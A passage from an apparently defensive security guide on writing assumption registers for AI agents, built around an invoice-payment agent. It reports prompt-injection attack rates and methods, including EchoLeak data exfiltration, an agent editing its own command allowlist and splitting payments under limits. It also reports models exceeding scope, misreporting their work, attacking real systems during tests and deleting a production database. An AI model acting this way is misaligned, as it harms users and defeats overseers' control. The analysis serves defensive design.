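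Administrators are easy to forget because they don't take part in the agent's daily work. Zhang keeps them in the trusted computing base of Agent libOS, since anyone with direct access to the database can alter the records of what happened. Any other row that relies on a log as evidence therefore also depends on trusting the administrators who could edit that log.

### Where published designs draw the line

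The table below compares how the designs treat the model, the harness and the person who grants permission. It also includes *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents.

| Design | Model | Harness | Person who grants permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AARM, by Errico | Untrusted | Untrusted, apart from AARM's own components | Partially trusted |
| AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues | Can't authorise anything | Trusted to intercept calls and deliver approvals | Trusted where the operator allows it |
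| Agent libOS, by Zhang | Output untrusted | Runtime trusted | Trusted when approving |
| Broker, by Dantuluri and Sundi | Untrusted | Enforcement points trusted | Trusted as the source of authority |
| Survey, by Dehghantanha | Weights trusted, output untrusted | Tool-execution layer trusted | Not listed |
| VET, by Grigor and colleagues | Trusted to follow its specification | Adversary | No such role |

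Five of the six designs do not rely on what the model writes. They differ more on the harness, partly because they divide it differently. Errico puts the whole orchestration layer outside the trust boundary and adds new components inside it, while Zhang builds a runtime and trusts that. Each trusts the part they contributed. This is natural, since some component has to do the enforcing, but a buyer needs evidence for that part as much as for any other.

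Dehghantanha's survey looks contradictory on whether to trust the model. It lists the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour) and system prompt among the components whose compromise undermines security. It also calls the model an untrusted code generator and says operators should assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Both statements can be true of the same system if they concern different properties. A company can trust that the weights are the ones the developer released without trusting what the model writes after reading a stranger's email.

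A team has to decide for each objective whether the model's failure could break it. The loss ceiling must hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. Tampered weights can't do worse than that, so if the payment service and the clerk do their jobs, the weights don't belong in the trusted computing base for this objective. They do belong in it for availability, because a tampered model could ignore valid invoices, and checking its proposals wouldn't help if it made none. The model's ordinary behaviour belongs there too, since an untampered model that misreads an invoice can cause the same delay. Calling the model's output untrusted doesn't remove this dependence.

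### The human approver

Many designs send difficult decisions to a person for approval. The assumption that this person will reject bad requests holds only if they have enough time, the right information and a manageable number of requests.

NIST's main concern is that constant requests can cause consent fatigue, in which people learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this with attacks on login systems in which criminals send a victim repeated confirmation requests until the victim approves one without thinking.

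An attacker may also be able to choose the number of requests. The invoice agent's availability objective allows for an outsider who sends 10,000 emails a day. If the agent passed only one in a hundred of these to the clerk, the clerk would have 100 extra cases a day, which would take almost 17 hours at ten minutes each. So the row has to include what keeps the number of requests low when someone is trying to raise it, not just the assumption that the clerk receives few.

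Even a careful approver may have wrong or inadequate information. Errico reports research in which attackers forged approval prompts, or made the prompt show something other than the action that would follow. AGATE addresses part of this by tying each approval to the exact details of the request, so that a changed recipient needs a new approval. But the approver still has to know whether the recipient is right, and a clerk who sees only an account number can't tell without something to compare it with.

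Errico also puts social engineering of approvers outside AARM's scope, and recommends training, better approval processes and splitting duties between people. A company that uses AARM would have to add to its own register the assumption that approvers won't be tricked. It can rely less on this assumption by limiting what an approval can do. In Agent libOS, for example, a person's approval can't replace a permission the agent lacks, so a mistaken approval has a limited effect.

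NIST gives no figures for how often people approve bad requests, and Errico cites studies of overload and rubber-stamping without giving a rate, so a company would need to measure its own approvers. The share of requests they approve is a poor measure by itself, because someone who approves 99% may be careless or may be receiving good requests. The company would learn more from how many known bad requests they catch and how long they spend on each decision, which is an average of 30 seconds at most if the clerk has 20 minutes for 40 payments.

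### The invoice agent's register

The invoice agent's register could begin with the rows below. Six are complete, and the model's row stays open until the company decides what to assume about the model. The first table lists the assumptions.

| Component | Property | Conditions | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Offers the model only the listed tools and passes on its calls unchanged | Current version and settings | Payee, confidentiality, availability, third parties |
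| Payment service | Refuses a 41st payment in a day and any payment above $5,000 | Its day runs from one evening check to the next | Loss ceiling |
| Credential service | Only the running agent can use the agent's credentials | No credential appears in a shared file, a log or the model's input | Payee, confidentiality |
| Supplier records | Each account number belongs to the named supplier | Nobody changes a number without the supplier's confirmation | Payee, availability |
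| Clerk | Spots any wrong payment the same evening and stops the agent | Checks every evening, has enough time, and sees each account number next to the confirmed one | Loss ceiling |
| Administrator | Raises the payment limits only when the head of finance orders it | Confirms each order in person | Loss ceiling |
| Model | Open | Open | Open |

The second table gives the remaining fields for the same components.

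| Component | Evidence | Owner | If false | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Code review | Software lead | An email could trigger actions that nobody intended to allow | The team installs a new version or adds a tool |
| Payment service | The supplier's contract, but no test | Head of finance | The loss before the evening check has no known limit | The supplier changes the service |
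| Credential service | A search of files and logs | Head of IT | A thief could make payments or read prices without the agent | Someone finds a credential in the wrong place |
| Supplier records | None, because the agent can edit them | Head of purchasing | Payments go to the wrong account until someone corrects the number | Anyone changes a supplier's bank details |
| Clerk | None | Head of finance | Up to $200,000 more could leave each day | The clerk, the ledger's layout or the number of payments changes |
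| Administrator | A change log that the administrator can edit | Head of IT | The limits could rise without anyone noticing | A new administrator starts or a limit changes |
| Model | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Filling in the conditions has revealed a problem with the loss ceiling. Suppose the clerk checks the ledger at 6 p.m., but the payment service restarts its count at midnight. An attacker who controls the agent could submit 40 payments before midnight and 40 more after. By the next check, 80 payments worth 400,000 dollars could have left the company, twice the ceiling. The company needs to ask the supplier when the count restarts, a question it could easily have missed if the row had just said "payment service: trusted".

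The row for supplier records is worse. The bank-change fraud would make its assumption false, and nothing in the present design prevents that fraud, so the head of purchasing can't honestly sign the row. The company will have to either change the design to make the assumption true or meet the payee objective without relying on it.

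## Deciding what to assume about the language model

The model's row in the invoice agent's register is still empty. The entry needs to be more specific than "trusted" or "untrusted", because a model can fail in several ways, and a design that withstands one may not withstand another. For example, the model could misread an invoice, follow instructions in a criminal's email, or make a payment that nobody asked for.

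### Five assumptions

The table runs from the assumption that relies most on the model to the one that relies on it least.

| Assumption | A design may rely on | It may not rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience: the model always follows its operator | Every rule in the standing instructions | The operator having foreseen every case |
| Random error: the model errs at random, at a known rate | Averages, spot checks, a second independent reading | Any single decision |
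| Attacker control: once hostile text is in the input, the attacker chooses the output | The model's behaviour on input that no outsider wrote | Anything the model writes after reading an outsider's text |
| Uninstructed action: the model may do harm with no attacker present | Limits enforced outside the model | Clean input, or the agent's own account of its work |
| Gap search: the model may search competently for gaps in its limits | Limits that capable testers have tried to break | Limits that hold only because nobody has looked for a way round them |

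Each row adds a kind of failure to the ones above it, so a design that withstands gap search also withstands the others. Such a design will usually cost more to build or let the agent do less.

If the model obeyed its operator perfectly, the standing instructions would be a complete defence against hijacking. The bank-change fraud would still work, because the model would update the record as its operator asked. The email doesn't contain the information needed to expose the fraud, so a better model can't solve this alone.

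Assuming that the model errs at random is reasonable for failures that no adversary causes. If the model misreads one invoice in 1,000 and makes 40 payments a day, it will make a wrong payment of at most 5,000 dollars about every 25 days, which the company can budget for. But these errors may cluster, because a model that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread that supplier's invoice every month.

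### The probabilistic trusted computing base

A trusted computing base normally consists of parts that behave predictably. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory so that the processor never runs anything stored there. Engineers can build other defences on it because it works every time. A language model is less predictable, since the same prompt can produce different outputs. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore describe a trusted computing base that includes a language model as probabilistic, and ask whether anyone could protect memory with a no-execute bit that only worked with some probability.

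They give three reasons why this undermines guarantees:

- An attacker can exploit even a small failure rate, as with their gatekeeper that wrongly admits 1% of unauthorised requests.
- Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, whereas engineers can formally verify security properties of conventional systems.
- Conventional systems have discrete instructions with clear boundaries, while language models work in continuous spaces. Attackers can use search and optimisation to find text that looks harmless and still causes a violation.

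Calling a model "probabilistic" emphasizes chance, which is probably the smaller part of the problem. An operator can make a model's output nearly repeatable by switching off random sampling, but would still have no proof of how the model will behave, and attackers could still find harmful inputs. Repeatability might even help an attacker, because a text that worked once would keep working.

A security guarantee can be sound even if an attack has some chance of succeeding. Each guess at a 128-bit encryption key has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of being right. Engineers accept this risk because the defender draws the key at random, so an attacker can't improve the odds by choosing guesses carefully. An attacker can improve the odds against a language model by choosing the input, since some inputs are much more likely to work than others.

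Christodorescu and colleagues recommend using deterministic information from outside the model to resolve what the model leaves uncertain. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic base. A defence can still be worth having without a proof.

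### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance that the gatekeeper fails at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A much better model doesn't help for long if the attacker can send more email. If the model fails only once in 10,000 attempts, an outsider who sends 10,000 emails a day has a 63% chance of succeeding within a day. To keep that daily chance to 1%, the company would need a model that fails about once in a million emails.

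The formula shows how quickly small rates add up, but measurements don't fit it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 test of an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a framework that simulates tools for office work, travel, chat and banking. Attacks aimed at five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, whereas the formula predicts near certainty.

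Later figures flatten in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) report results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

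| Model and source | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The most likely explanation is that each test averages over scenarios of unequal difficulty. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the others, for an average of 1%. After 300 attempts in each scenario, the attack will have succeeded at least once in nearly all of the vulnerable scenarios, which are only half of the total. The measured figure is therefore about 50%, instead of the 95% expected if the attack worked 1% of the time in every scenario.

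A company with one agent can't tell from the average which half its agent is in. If it is in the weak half, an attacker who makes 300 attempts will almost certainly succeed. CAISI recommends looking at each harmful task separately, because its five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files for ransom. For the invoice agent, how often an email can change bank details matters far more than how often it can produce an odd reply.

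### Attackers who choose, reuse and combine

The formula also treats attempts as random draws, while a real attacker looks for inputs that work. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model is now two years old and the percentages are out of date, but a company that had relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated how often attacks could succeed, even with no change to its agent.

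*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger sample from a public competition, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. A participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email, and had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often on agents that call tools, as the invoice agent does, at a rate of 4.82% compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

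Those rates include all the failed attempts made while developing a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. So once someone has found a working attack, the success rate that matters to the victim is closer to 50% than to 0.5%. At 50%, an attacker who sends five emails has a 97% chance that at least one works.

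The attacker doesn't have to search for a working attack on the victim's system either. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A criminal could therefore develop a text elsewhere and send the company only the finished version. A limit on emails per sender wouldn't stop this, and the log would contain no series of failed attempts beforehand. But none of the attacks taken from the vulnerable model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

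Unlike most criminals, the participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies, as anyone corresponding with the invoice agent could.

Adding filters helps less than it seems to if the filters are themselves language models. Three filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But if an attack that gets past one filter has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the three together miss $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or one attack in 400.

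A case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) suggests that such failures are correlated. CAISI combined two conventional software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack that got past several AI-based protections. The full chain worked about half the time. If those protections had failed rarely and independently, the chain would almost never have worked, because it had to get past all of them.

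### Injection results since late 2025

Published robustness figures have been unreliable against attackers who adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and co-authors in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Fixed collections of attacks go out of date quickly, so Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

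Anthropic's system cards, which report its testing of each model, show that a model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In the graphical interface, as the table above shows, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that only to 57.1%.

The later Opus 4.8 did worse against attacks in coding tests. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The two tests may have differed in more than the model, so Opus 4.8 was not necessarily weaker. But a company that had written "0% in coding" into its register would have had to review that entry.

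The best models now resist prompt injection very well in tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be above zero. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier, a security expert, concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The register therefore cannot include the obedience assumption, but the choice of model can still make a large difference.

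### Harm without an attacker

An injection test doesn't measure how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such cases. The National Law Review explains their central term, "SI control incident", as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures the operator uses to set the task's scope or maintain human oversight. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions. An event that only presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident is a "near-miss".

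"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal uses an email to trick the invoice agent into paying them, the agencies treat the payment as instructed. If the agent breaks the company's purchasing rules by renewing a software subscription on its own initiative, that could be a control incident.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the definition leaves out injected actions. Its author helped found a security company and his recommendations are close to what such companies sell, but a team that took the definition as the full scope of its defences would still miss prompt injection. The definition makes more sense as a way of sorting incidents by cause. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its general incident guidance along similar lines,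 with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The company loses the same money whichever the cause, so its objectives should cover both. The evidence for each cause is different, so the assumptions about each should stay separate.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. Several of them amount to advice about what not to rely on:

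- Operators should keep the agent away from its monitors and logs, and treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor.
- Investigators should verify key facts with humans, and cross-check with models from outside the family of the model involved.
- After an incident, operators should confirm that the containment works before they restart the agent, for example by replaying what happened against the strengthened controls.

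Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often some models exceeded their scope in a simulated security test by AISI. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity and GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

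GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. It also often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. These two findings are more useful for designing an invoice agent than the percentage, because they show that a model can break a written limit even when it is clear, and that a request for approval provides no protection unless someone with authority answers it.

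OpenAI's own tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one test GPT-6 Astra never left the permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards left it in 48% of cases. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

These results can be consistent with each other. OpenAI created the test that produced the 48% result after an incident involving its earlier models, and a developer can correct a failure it knows about while others remain. AISI says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still an open problem. A company therefore can't assume that an out-of-scope rate measured in one setting applies in another, even for the same model.

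In autumn 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't reliable enough to release. Eastern Eye quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but a newer version can be worse in the one respect that a design depends on. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra. In early tests it was also less resistant to users' attempts to get round its rules, and OpenAI adjusted it in response.

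Because the invoice agent's reports may be inaccurate, the clerk needs to use the payment service's own ledger for the evening check. If the clerk relied on the agent's summary of the day's payments, the clerk could miss a concealed injection or an omitted problem.

### A model that looks for gaps

A model that tends to exceed its scope is more dangerous if it is also good at finding ways to do so. The October practices tell operators to design controls expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some models already look for ways around a task's rules.

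Evidence about models' ability came in December. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate weakness, and instructed models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost 168 dollars. AISI had misconfigured a router, which gave the models a better starting position than intended.

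The models were told to attack, so the result is evidence of their skill, not of whether they are inclined to attack. The network had no security staff to respond, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infobae reports that in separate tests of GPT-6.2, no model managed to attack a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. A design may therefore still rely on a strong limit, but it should not depend on a weak limit going unnoticed.

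The invoice agent runs no code and has few tools, which gives a model less room to search for ways around its limits, but gaps remain. To pay a 9,000-dollar invoice, it could make two payments of 4,500 dollars, and the payment service would accept both. A model might do this without an attacker or any bad intention, because it is trying hard to finish its task.

### When to give the model credit

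One option is not to rely on the model's behavior at all. The advantage is that the percentages above no longer matter. If software outside the model pays only accounts that an employee has confirmed, an attacker who controls every word the model writes still can't redirect a payment. The company doesn't have to revisit that conclusion when it changes models or when someone publishes a new attack.

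This works when an outside rule can express the objective using data that the agent can't alter. For example, such a rule can check whether an account number matches the confirmed one or calculate a daily total. Most objectives about irreversible effects on money, permissions and stored data can probably take this form, sometimes in a stricter version that also blocks a few legitimate actions.

The opposing position is that many objectives can't be met without some trust in the model. For example, a company may want its purchasing agent to compare products from different vendors without being swayed by instructions hidden in their web pages. Fixed rules can check that each proposed purchase is within budget and from an approved vendor, but they can't check whether the agent chose the better product, because that is the judgement the company wanted the model to make. The company has to assume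 the model has some resistance to hidden instructions, or choose the product itself.

Measurements are also worth using in such cases. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attack success rates differed sharply between models and that such comparisons can inform users' choice of model. General capability is a poor substitute for these measurements. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack, and with 13 models the correlation could easily have been due to chance.

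Crediting measured robustness is sound under some conditions:

- The objective tolerates a stated number of failures instead of none.
- Each failure is small or reversible, so that a wrong estimate doesn't ruin the company.
- The evidence comes from attackers who adapt, working on the company's own kind of agent with its own tools.
- Somebody measures again when the model changes.

These conditions are realistic for a purchasing agent that buys office supplies, but not for one that signs ten-year contracts. In that case, the company should have a person make the final choice.

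The two positions can coexist in one system. A robust model gives the outside rules fewer bad proposals to block and staff fewer false alarms to handle, even where no security objective depends on its robustness. But the company shouldn't weaken those rules just because the model rarely triggers them, since that would put the model back into the trusted computing base without an explicit decision to trust it.

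### The invoice agent's model row

Two of the company's five objectives, the payee objective and the loss ceiling, concern account numbers and sums, so rules outside the model can express them. Such rules can also express the confidentiality objective if software decides which records the model may read while it answers a given supplier, because a model that has never received a competitor's prices can't disclose them or hint at them.

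The third-party objective is harder to meet, because no fixed rule recognises every way of asking for money. The company tolerates no loss here, and the money at risk belongs to suppliers, so it can't accept even a low failure rate on their behalf. It can adopt a stricter rule, such as letting the agent send only sentences that employees wrote in advance. The agent could then no longer answer unusual questions, but a clerk could take those over.

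Availability does depend on the model, and any real model will overlook some valid invoices, so the company can't guarantee that every valid invoice will be paid within five working days. The head of finance changes the tolerated loss to allow one valid invoice in 1,000 to take longer, reasoning that an unpaid supplier will send a reminder. The company can check this rate only by counting late payments across many invoices.

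The single open row therefore becomes two, shown here as columns.

| Field | Payments, records and replies | Reading invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Property | None: an attacker may choose any output, and the model may act uninstructed or look for gaps | Proposes the correct payment for a valid invoice, or passes it to a clerk, at least 999 times in 1,000 |
| Conditions | Always | Current model version, and no other sender's text in the same input |
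| Objectives | Payee, loss ceiling, confidentiality, third parties | Availability |
| Evidence | None needed | None yet |
| Owner | Head of finance | Software lead |
| If false | Not applicable, because the design asks nothing of the model | More suppliers wait too long for their money |
| Reopen when | Anyone proposes to rely on the model for one of these objectives | The model, the instructions or the mix of invoices changes |

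The condition about other senders assumes that a hostile email affects only its own run, so it can't stop the model from reading somebody else's invoice. This is an assumption about the harness, so it must also go in the harness's row. It fails if a hijacked run can change a supplier's bank details, because later runs will use them.

The left-hand column commits the company to a design it doesn't yet have. The payment service and the clerk support the loss ceiling, subject to the weaknesses already listed in the register. Nothing outside the model yet checks the payee, restricts which records the model reads or limits what it writes to suppliers.

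## Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

A register can hold only the assumptions that somebody on the team thought of. In the four cases below, companies had sensible-looking controls, some of which worked as intended. The failures came through something else the design relied on that nobody had checked. The companies didn't publish security objectives, so the ones given here are reconstructions. The cases also can't show how often a written list prevents harm, because assumptions that hold don't lead to incident reports.

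### Outside email in an employees-only assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their mailboxes, files and chats. A reasonable objective for it would be "Nobody outside the company learns anything from Copilot that an employee didn't choose to send them."

Researchers at Aim Labs found a way to break this with a single email, in an attack they called EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they told Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711. The email stayed in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about an ordinary topic. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions. It put sensitive information into a web address, which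 the employee's browser contacted automatically.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes four controls that were in place. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but missed the attacker's because they seemed to address the human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites, but didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The other two controls worked as configured. Only employees could log in to Copilot, and no outsider did. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, and it contacted one of them, a Microsoft Teams site that would pass a request on to any outside address.

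The design therefore relied on two unstated assumptions:

- Everything in an employee's mailbox comes from people who may influence what Copilot does with company data.
- An approved site doesn't send data anywhere else.

Nobody could have signed off on the first assumption, since anyone can email an employee. The engineers responsible for the Teams service could probably have refuted the second if asked. If both had been written down, the designers would have had to separate outside email from internal data or make sure displaying an answer couldn't send anything out.

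Microsoft said that the flaw affected no customers. Ravia concludes that products like Copilot need a new kind of runtime guardrail, which Aim had developed. Another classifier might well help, but it would need its own register entry, because the design would again rely on it to recognise hostile text. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a different attack on Copilot, in which the user had to click a link. The data left by another route, but the attacker's text again arrived in a message from outside, so blocking these routes one at a time leaves the assumption about incoming messages in place.

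### A list of safe commands that the agent could edit

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could run commands automatically if they were on an approved list. The objective behind such a list is roughly "No command runs on a developer's machine unless the developer has agreed to it."

The list of allowed commands was in a settings file that the agent could edit. An injected instruction could make the agent add a command to the list and then run it, and the check against the list would still work correctly. The design depended on the unwritten assumption that only the developer would change the list.

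Christodorescu and colleagues, who include the Amp attack among eleven on real agents, classify this as a failure of tamper resistance. That principle requires that the untrusted part of a system can't alter the checks or the policy they apply. The researchers recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and having a person approve any changes. A register entry would also have pointed to this problem, because the team would have had to record in the evidence field how it knew that only the developer could write to the file. Someone could have tested that by asking the agent to edit it.

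Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, the original disclosure, says that the Amp team fixed the problem promptly after learning of it in July 2025. It adds that the model could have changed the settings by itself, without any injection.

The repair also depends on an assumption. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, discusses Johann Rehberger's finding that if two coding agents share a machine, an attacker can trick each into loosening the other's settings. Preventing an agent from editing its own settings is therefore enough only while no other agent can edit them. A developer can break this assumption by installing a second agent, without changing the first.

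### Test machines that could reach the internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can attack computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to steal a hidden piece of text from another machine. The security objective is presumably that the model attacks nothing outside the exercise.

The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the test environments had it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the environments, and says that neither company knew. A later Anthropic assessment, from September 2026, counts four incidents across seven runs. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In another,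 Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Some controls held, such as running the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. But Anthropic had left out the safeguards that normally block attacks, to measure what the models could do without them. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The decision to leave those safeguards out therefore depended on a single assumption about the network.

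This assumption was written down in every prompt, but only as a statement to the model, with no evidence and no owner. It gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In a register, the evidence could have been a failed attempt to open a website from inside a test machine. Naming an owner would also have helped, because when two companies share a system, each can believe the other has closed the network. Anthropic says that carefully checking all routes to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

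The search for incidents had the same weakness. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The review left out a set of runs that also had access, including one from January that turned out to be the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The criticism seems fair, because nothing in the testing process had prompted anyone to check the network again.

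Assumptions about models also failed, including that a model would stop once it saw that its targets were real. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

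The other assumption is that a second model will catch what the first one gets wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. They caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably detected this kind of behaviour. A second model can be useful, but its failures aren't independent of the first model's if it relies on that model's explanation.

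Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that models had taken further unintended actions on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The instructions ruled out steps such as logging in but didn't mention submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had relied on the list of forbidden steps being complete.

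### A token for managing domain names

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which held customers' reservations. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody was attacking it.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file, used it to send the request to Railway, which hosted the database, and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

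The objective would have been "No work in the staging environment can destroy customers' live data." PocketOS had several things in place that seemed to protect it:

- The agent was working in staging.
- Written rules told it not to take destructive actions unless the user asked.
- The token had been made for adding and removing domain names.
- There were backups.

Crane says that he did not know the token could also delete volumes, and that the company would never have stored it had it known. His account is very direct evidence that writing an assumption down can matter. If the company had written down "this token can change only domain names," someone would have had to look for evidence and would have found the token's real permissions.

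Railway and its customer disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the token had the broadest of several available scopes and that the process for creating it didn't make the choice clear. The narrower tokens he lists cover a single workspace, project or environment. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live data, but one that covered production might still have been able to delete it, even if PocketOS wanted it only for managing domain names.

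Crane also reports that the volume's backups disappeared with it and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site and later recovered all the data. Crane's customers still spent a Saturday without records of who was coming to collect a car.

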